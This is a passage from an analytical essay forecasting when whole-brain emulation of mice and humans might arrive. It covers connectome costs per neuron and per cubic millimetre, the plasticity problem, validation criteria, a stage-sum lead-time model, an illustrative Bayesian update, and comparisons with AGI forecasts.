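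His estimated cost for a mouse emulation is three to six times his budget for a first mouse connectome. Applying the same ratio to his $100 billion for a first human connectome gives $300–560 billion for a first human emulation. That is within his error margin but well above his central estimate for the emulation, which is lower than his estimate for the connectome alone.

His dates leave little time between connectome and emulation. Even if E11 Bio finishes its mouse connectome on schedule in 2029, an emulation would have to follow within about ten years to arrive in the 2030s. If the connectome arrives between 2033 and 2038, as Wellcome hopes, that limit falls to between one and six years. His date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, is just before 2049, the earliest date in another published guess for a human connectome from expanded tissue.

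Schons doubts that AI will speed up every part of the work, which has dozens of interdependent steps. Many of them involve handling tissue, and the chemistry limits how fast that can be done. Eon is more optimistic. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans a mouse brain emulation within two years, or by March 2028. No project plans to finish a mouse connectome by then, so Eon would have to guess most of the wiring.

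### The plasticity objection

Some sceptics think the date of the first emulation will depend on plasticity, the way synapses change with experience, and little on the connectome. Nearly all whole-brain models keep their synapses fixed. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form a lasting memory. Sandberg and Bostrom's species-level standard includes the ability to learn, so a model with fixed synapses wouldn't meet it.

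Some changes to synapses last less than a second, others take hours, and new connections grow over days or weeks. Sleep, hormones and drugs affect the slower changes, which depend on chemistry inside the cell that models mostly leave out. The slower changes are also hard to observe, because a connectome scan destroys the brain and so can't show the same synapses before and after learning.

The first fly models that learn show both progress and the size of the problem. Asis let only the connections from Kenyon cells to the mushroom body's output neurons change, using a rule based on measurements in living flies. After the model received an odour with a punishment signal, the response of the output neurons that favour approach fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes a second. The model's response to an odour without punishment changed little. It then learned a second odour 85% as strongly as a previously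 untrained model did, while keeping most of the first memory.

Asis had to inject the punishment by stimulating 12 dopamine neurons directly, because the model can't sense pain. With a learning rule that could only weaken synapses, the model learned the first lesson but couldn't repeatedly unlearn and relearn it. With a second rule, which also strengthened synapses when dopamine arrived before the odour, it got through all four cycles. A wrong rule can therefore pass a short test and fail a longer one. The code for the relearning test isn't public, so nobody else can check that result yet.

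Minnick and colleagues also taught their fly to avoid an odour by changing 8,377 of its 11.75 million connections, or 0.07%. Until they repaired its sense of smell, the fly learned to avoid the odour even when the punishment came without it. The changed synapses are among the best studied in the fly, and nobody knows how many other learning rules its brain uses.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that researchers largely have to work out the rules only once. Individuals differ mainly in their wiring, while the rules for changing it are probably much the same across a species, so researchers can reuse them in every later emulation. If the rules are also similar in mice and humans, much of the research could happen in mice while the human brain is still being mapped, and it need not add to the delay.

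This argument is stronger on cost than on timing. The lead time ends with the first human emulation, which has to wait for the whole research programme, however cheap later emulations are. The argument therefore depends on how many rules there are and how well those found in mice apply to people. Neither is known, and a finished mouse connectome would not settle either.

### A validated emulation of a small brain

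Forecasters can't tell from a connectome milestone how long the modelling will take, so they need a separate milestone for a validated emulation of a small brain. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard tests for validating one. The Carboncopies Foundation wants evaluators to compare a model's internal activity with the animal's, including when the animal isn't performing a task, instead of only checking whether the model reaches food. The table combines these proposals with the controls used in the fly models.

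| Test | What would pass | Fly models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Predicts recordings of most neurons that the modellers held back, at rest and during behaviour | Not shown for the whole brain |
| Interventions | Silencing or stimulating a neuron has the same effect as in the animal | Most of Shiu's predictions confirmed; 7 of 15 pathways in the later test |
| Behaviour | Several behaviours without pre-trained controllers or hand-written steering | Not shown |
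| Learning | Learns, unlearns and relearns, with its own senses supplying the reward or punishment | One kind of synapse, with injected punishment |
| Controls | Fails when its wiring is shuffled, and does better than a simple script | Passes the shuffle; script not tested |
| Checking | Another team reruns it from public code and data | Partly possible |

The larval zebrafish may pass the activity test first, because researchers have already published a benchmark for predicting its activity. The fly has more behaviours with known circuits, so it offers a better test of interventions. Whichever species is emulated first will give the first measured delay. Schons's estimate of 3 to 8 years implies a delay of 5 to 10 years for the fly, counting from the 2024 map, and 3 to 8 years for the zebrafish, whose connectome is due about now.

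## Revising the human estimate when a milestone is reached

The simplest way to turn finished connectomes into a forecast is to track the cost per neuron. Each neuron in the worm's map cost about $16,500 in 2025 dollars, and recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. The cost fell 165-fold between 1986 and 2025, or by half every 5.3 years. At the same pace, it would reach $10 in the early 2040s and $1 around 2060. A mouse connectome would cost about $700 million at $10 per neuron, and a human one would cost $86 billion at $1 per neuron.

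The online summary by Zanichelli and colleagues is far more optimistic. Its chart projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, so a human connectome would fit within a $100 billion budget in four years. To fall from $100 per neuron in 2025 to $1 in 2030, the cost would have to halve every nine months, seven times as fast as it has since 1986.

The mouse budgets make that hard to believe. The cheapest, at $115 million, is $1.64 per neuron, and it assumes that cheap light microscopes, Google's tracing program PATHFINDER and proofreaders at $10 an hour all perform as well as their advocates hope. The middle budget is $13 per neuron. Free proofreading would lower that only to about $5, because the microscopes and computing would still cost $340 million.

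### Why the trend is weak evidence

The trend has very few points. Zanichelli and colleagues plot their best estimates for the worm, fruit fly and zebrafish projects, and add experts' estimates of current costs. The zebrafish map is also unfinished, so its figure of $100 per neuron is provisional. The same calculation would reach $1 per neuron in about 2072 if the final figure were $200, and in about 2051 if it were $50.

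Each project also mapped a different animal, so the trend line reflects differences between their neurons as well as better methods. Schons puts the present cost for mice at more than $1,000 per neuron. From that starting point, the same halving time would bring the cost for mice to $10 per neuron around 2060, not the early 2040s. Recent evidence from within one species doesn't show a steady fall, since proofreading took 28 minutes per neuron for the FlyWire female and 32 for the male fly.

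The New Indian Express reports that researchers hope connectomes will become cheaper much as genome sequencing did. Sequencing prices were easy to compare over time because every human genome is about the same length. Cost per neuron is harder to compare across species because the amount of tissue per neuron varies. Dividing brain volume by neuron count gives about 290 cubic micrometres per neuron in a fly, 7,100 in a mouse and 14,000 in a human.

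Cost per cubic millimetre is a better unit for comparing mammals, because most of the costs depend on volume. A forecaster can also calculate this cost for a partial block of mouse cortex years before anyone finishes the whole brain. The table takes its costs from earlier projects and budgets, and the zebrafish brain's volume, 0.08 cubic millimetres, from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Project or budget | Cost per neuron | Cost per mm³ |
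|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | $16,500 | $0.8–2.5 billion |
| Larval zebrafish, provisional | $100 | $125 million |
| MICrONS mouse block, mostly uncorrected | $830 | $100 million |
| Whole mouse, middle budget | $13 | $1.8 million |
| Whole mouse, Schons's $100 million | $1.43 | $200,000 |
| Whole human for $100 billion | $1.16 | $83,000 |

If a mouse map cost $100 million, its cost per neuron would seem almost low enough for a human map, but its cost per cubic millimetre would still have to fall by more than half. Even per cubic millimetre, the worm and zebrafish costs are a poor guide to mammals, because small animals have far more neurons in each cubic millimetre and the worm's volume includes its whole body.

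A human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so if a mouse connectome costs $900 million, a human one would cost $2.2 trillion at the same price per cubic millimetre. Reducing that to $100 billion would take a 22-fold fall in cost, or about 24 years if costs halve every 5.3 years. If the mouse connectome costs $100 million instead, the wait after it is finished would be about seven years.

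A cheap mouse connectome in 2038 would suggest an earlier date for human brain emulation than a $900 million one in 2033. The evidence for how quickly costs halve is weak, but this comparison holds for any steady halving time longer than about 19 months.

### Adding up the stages

Cost alone doesn't give a date, because some stages take time however much money is available. A rough lead time comes from adding up the stages:

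*L* = *B* + *V* / (*n* × *r*) + *H* / *W* + *F*

*B* is the time to build the facility, *V* the volume of the brain, *n* the number of microscopes and *r* the volume each one images in a year. *H* is the hours of correction and *W* the proofreaders' combined hours per year. *F* is the functional work left after the map, which means fitting the model to recordings and testing it. The clock starts when a sponsor orders the microscopes, so a lead time counted from today must also include the wait for that order.

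For electron microscopes, *r* is about 4 cubic millimetres a year, based on the estimate that imaging a human brain would take 300,000 microscope-years. For light-sheet microscopes as fast as the Allen Institute's ExA-SPIM, *r* would be about 75 cubic millimetres a year, if someone could make them sharp enough.

The table's boldest assumption is that better software will make proofreading a hundred times faster than PATHFINDER's claimed rate. At the claimed rate, proofreading a human brain would take 17.9 billion hours, or about 1,000 years for a staff of 9,000, which is more people than work on brain emulation and neighbouring fields worldwide. The hundredfold improvement would cut this to ten years and about $13 billion in wages.

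The building times are guesses. The ten years for functional work is the upper end of the 5 to 10 years that Schons's forecast implies for the fly.

| Stage, in years | 30,000 electron microscopes | 3,000 electron microscopes | 3,000 light-sheet microscopes | Which result measures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the facility | 10 | 3 | 3 | Neither a fly nor a mouse map |
| Imaging | 10 | 100 | 5 | Mouse map |
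| Correction | 10 | 10 | 10 | Mouse map; fly map weakly |
| Functional work | 10 | 10 | 10 | Neither; needs a working emulation |
| Total, one stage at a time | 40 | 123 | 28 | |
| Total, with overlap | 21 | 108 | 16 | |

The overlapped totals assume that each microscope starts work when it arrives, which saves half the building time. Proofreaders start a year after the first microscopes arrive and, where they can keep up, finish a year after the last image. Half the functional work, such as finding the rules by which synapses change, happens in smaller animals while the map is being made. Wellcome's mouse forecast also overlaps its stages.

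Wellcome hopes for a mouse connectome between 2033 and 2038. If a sponsor waited for one and it arrived in that period, the estimated date for a human emulation would be between 2049 and 2054 with the light-sheet microscopes and overlapping stages. With 30,000 electron microscopes, it would be between 2054 and 2059 if the stages overlapped, or between 2073 and 2078 if they ran one at a time. Readers can replace assumptions like these with their own in Zanichelli and colleagues' open calculator for brain emulation budgets.

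### What a fly or mouse result changes

A finished mouse map would give a direct measurement of *r*. If the team's electron microscopes sustained 200 million voxels a second, the top of the present range, instead of the 127 million assumed here, the human scan would need 190,000 microscope-years. That would shorten the scan by less than four years with 30,000 microscopes and by 37 years with 3,000. A forecaster who expects modest funding would therefore revise the estimate about ten times as much.

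A mouse map would also show how many hours of correction each cubic millimetre needs, and forecasters could most easily misread a success on this measure. The hundredfold improvement in the table corresponds to correcting a whole mouse brain with 37 person-years of labour, less than the 44 the male fly took. A mouse project that needed 3,700 person-years, as PATHFINDER's claimed rate implies, would be a great success by present standards but would still leave the human term at 1,000 years with the same staff. Any report of a mouse connectome's cost should therefore include the number of person-years.

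Hours measured in mice may not carry over exactly to humans, whose longer axons add work. But Zanichelli and colleagues cite a comparison in which neurons in macaque cortex received two to five times fewer synapses than those in mice, so there may be fewer small branches to attach.

Another fly map would test the software on finer fibres at a thousandth of the cost, but it would give little information about how fast mammalian tissue can be imaged and none about keeping millions of sections intact.

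Neither kind of map would measure the functional term. Schons thinks that recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, "if at all", while the trend in recording speed suggests the early 2050s. A perfect mouse connectome in 2033 would not bring the date forward, but a validated fly or zebrafish emulation would if it showed that researchers can infer what unrecorded neurons do from their structure.

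### An illustrative update

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how much a milestone should change a forecast. The probabilities in this example are invented. Let *A* be the claim that automation has solved proofreading for the mouse, meaning that it works at PATHFINDER's claimed rate or better. Let *M* be the publication of a mouse connectome that cost less than $1 billion, by the end of 2033. A forecaster starts at even odds on *A*, and judges that *M* has a probability of 0.4 if *A* is true and 0.02 if it is false. If the map appears:

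*P*(*A* | *M*) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.20 / 0.21 ≈ 95%

If it does not appear:

*P*(*A* | no *M*) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.30 / 0.79 ≈ 38%

Success is strong evidence because it is hard to fake. At the older proofreading rate, correcting a mouse brain would cost $6.3 billion even at $10 an hour. The 0.02 allows for a project that hides donated labour or counts a half-finished map as complete. Failure is weak evidence because many other things could prevent a mouse connectome from being finished by 2033, including the loss of federal money, damaged tissue or slow microscopes. The forecaster therefore gives success only a 40% chance even when the software works.

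The forecaster should also expect the mouse connectome to be late, since the overall probability of having it by January 2034 is only 21%.

To turn these percentages into years, suppose the forecaster expects a human emulation in 50 years on average if *A* is true and 90 if it is false. The starting estimate is 70 years. Success would cut it to about 52, and failure would raise it to about 75. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes balance (a 21% chance of an 18-year cut against a 79% chance of a 5-year rise). They must, because a forecaster who expected the result to move the estimate in one direction on average should already have moved it.

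The result depends heavily on funding and on the definition of a finished map:

| Case | Chance of *M* if *A* is true | Chance of *M* if *A* is false | *A* after success | *A* after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.4 | 0.02 | 95% | 38% |
| Hardly any funding | 0.1 | 0.02 | 83% | 48% |
| Fully funded from 2027 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 98% | 17% |
| Loose definition of a map | 0.4 | 0.15 | 73% | 41% |

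Failure to produce a map is serious evidence against automation if the project was fully funded, but it should barely change the forecast if the project had hardly any funding. Forecasters should therefore set their probabilities before the result arrives and write down how much money they expect the project to get.

Intermediate results should also change the estimate. If the Harvard team publishes its 10 cubic millimetres in 2028 with nearly every neuron corrected, most of the update on *A* should happen then. Applying the full 20-to-1 ratio again when the whole mouse brain is mapped would count the same evidence about software twice. By then, the mouse map would mainly be evidence about tissue handling and tracing axons across a whole brain.

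### Outcomes and the revisions they warrant

The human connectome and the human emulation need separate revisions. In the table, "fast" means by 2033 and "cheap" means under $1 billion.

| Outcome for the mouse | Human connectome | Human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and cheap | Much earlier if correction took tens of person-years; somewhat earlier if it took thousands | Earlier, but by less, since the functional work remains |
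| Fast and costly | Little change in imaging; later if the money went on proofreaders | Little change or later |
| Late for lack of money | No change under a stated level of funding; later by the length of the gap if the forecast includes the chance of funding | The same |
| Late for technical reasons | Later, by an amount that depends on the stage that failed | Later by at least as much, unless functional work was already the slower part |
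| Map without a working model | No change | Later, by at least the extra years the mouse takes |

A fast and costly mouse connectome would be less encouraging than it looks. Suppose a government paid $8 billion and hired thousands of proofreaders to produce one. The project would show that a team can slice and image a whole mammalian brain without fatal gaps, which nobody knows today. But it would also suggest that the software had fallen short, because good software would have made so many proofreaders unnecessary. At the same cost per cubic millimetre, a human connectome would cost $19 trillion.

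When a project is late, the revision depends on how much time the score sheet records as lost to funding and how much to methods. If the microscopes ran at their planned speed until the grant ended, that speed is still valid evidence and only the schedule has slipped. Funding is an obstacle even for modest steps. The summary by Zanichelli and colleagues lists a first mouse connectome among projects costing $100 million or more, partial human connectomes at $1 billion or more, and human emulation at $10 billion or more, paid for by a coalition on the scale of CERN. A sponsor unwilling to fund the mouse connectome is unlikely to fund human emulation.

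Some technical problems get worse at human scale than others. If a mouse team loses one section in a million, a human project with the same loss rate would have roughly 2,400 times as many gaps, and each gap could cut many axons. Slow microscopes are less worrying because a project with more funding can buy more of them.

Schons's forecast for the fly allows 5 to 10 years from connectome to emulation, so it would be unremarkable to have no mouse emulation five years after the mouse connectome. If there is still none after ten years, a forecaster should start lengthening *F* for humans as well, because researchers can record a much smaller share of human neurons than of mouse neurons. The worm has had a connectome for 40 years without an emulation, though for most of that time researchers lacked its connection strengths and had very little funding.

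### How AI distorts past durations

Connectome projects were completed with very different levels of automation, so their durations shouldn't be fitted with a single trend line. Gerry Rubin of Janelia, who joined the Cambridge laboratory as a student in 1971, recalls in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the worm group took about two years to realize its computer was too weak to do the tracing.

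For the male fly, software did most of that work. Michał Januszewski of Google describes a generative model that fills in the tissue missing between slabs so that the tracing program can continue across the seams.

The worm project mapped about 20 neurons a year from 1969 to 1984, and the male fly project mapped about 32,000 a year. Most of that 1,600-fold gain came from replacing hand tracing, a change that can't be repeated. Labour per neuron fell from perhaps 150–300 hours to about half an hour, and future software can save at most that half hour.

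Projects also have longer histories than their usual stated durations suggest. MICrONS is usually said to have taken seven years, but the neuroscientist Clay Reid told the Allen Institute that it "started almost exactly 20 years ago", soon after the first paper in the field. Developing methods that a new project could use from the start took up part of those earlier years.

The safest way to use past projects is to take each stage's speed from the most recent project and ignore total durations. AI has done little to speed up cutting tissue or moving samples through a microscope. In the stage sum, even if software did all the correction and functional work instantly, the 30,000 electron microscopes would still need 15 years from their first delivery, and the 3,000 light-sheet microscopes would need about seven.

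### The date to beat

The hope of emulating a human before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives depends on when each is expected, and forecasts of AGI are moving faster than forecasts of emulation. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a forecast of August 2028 for what it calls weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports later median dates of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records), conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

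| Forecast of AGI | Date | Brain milestones due by then |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | Harvard's 10 mm³ mouse block |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | E11 Bio's mouse map, if it is on time |
| Superforecasters | 2047 | Mouse map by any published forecast |
| Experts | 2050 | Human emulation, if Schons's optimistic date holds |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. The institute's panel had to imagine AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, the institute said in another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

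Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, or grows six- to eightfold a year. If this growth continued for even a few more years, the Metaculus dates would look more realistic than the panel's.

Schons calls the late 2040s an optimistic date for a human emulation, and even that is more than a decade after the Metaculus dates for AGI. If those dates are right, AGI will also arrive before the period when Wellcome hopes for a mouse connectome. A forecaster who waited for the mouse connectome to settle the question would then get the answer too late to use it, and AI systems would be doing much of the remaining work.

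By one estimate, emulating a human brain after AGI arrives would take at least six months if every step worked the first time, and more realistically over a year, with about $10 billion spent on equipment. Researchers would first need to learn how neurons change with experience, and neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature before anyone can test them. They would then have to scan a mouse and check that its emulation behaves properly before attempting a human. The chemical preparation takes weeks no matter how intelligent the planner is. By the same estimate, everything the field spends before AGI would shorten this wait by two weeks to three months.

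The six-month figure looks too short. Scanning a human brain with the fastest plausible light-sheet microscopes would take 16,000 microscope-years, so a three-month scan would need 64,000 microscopes that don't exist yet. Unless AI also sped up factories a great deal, building them could take longer than all the other steps together. A lag of several years after AGI seems more likely to me than one year, though that is a guess about how quickly the microscopes could be manufactured.

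Early AGI could bring human emulation forward, even if there were a long lag between the two. If AGI arrived in 2032 and human emulation followed five years later, emulation would come about a decade before even Schons's optimistic date, provided someone still wanted it enough to fund it. That would change the estimated date for humans more than most mouse results could.

For emulation to come first, someone would have to start soon. The most favourable total in the stage sum is 16 years, which assumes light-sheet microscopes that nobody has built and software a hundred times better than PATHFINDER's claimed rate. To finish before the superforecasters' date of 2047, a sponsor would have to order the microscopes by 2031, two years before the earliest date in Wellcome's goal for the mouse. Even a sponsor who ordered them now could not finish before the Metaculus date of 2032.
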